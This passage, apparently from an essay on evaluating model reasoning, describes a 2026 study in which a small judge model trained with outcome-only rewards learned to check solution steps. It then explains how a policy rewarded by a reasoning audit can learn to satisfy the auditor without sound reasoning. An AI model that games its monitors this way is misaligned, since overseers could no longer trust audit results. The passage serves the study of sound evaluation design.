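Model audits are the easiest of these tests to turn into a reward, and small models are getting better at them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to label each step of a solution and then predict whether the solution was right. Only the prediction earned a reward, yet the judge reached an F1 score of 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. It scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did when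 prompted to do the same task, but lower than the older o1-mini. The training needed only 3,200 solutions labeled right or wrong. Checking steps evidently helped the judge predict outcomes, so rewarding correct predictions improved its reasoning about other models' solutions.

When an audit of the reasoning is used as the reward, the policy can learn to satisfy the auditor, so passing that audit is no longer good evidence that the reasoning is sound. Using a different language model for the final test helps only partly, because judges miss many of the same errors. Tests that cut the reasoning short or alter the problem don't rely on any model's opinion of the text, so a policy that had only learned to write convincing steps would be less likely to pass them.
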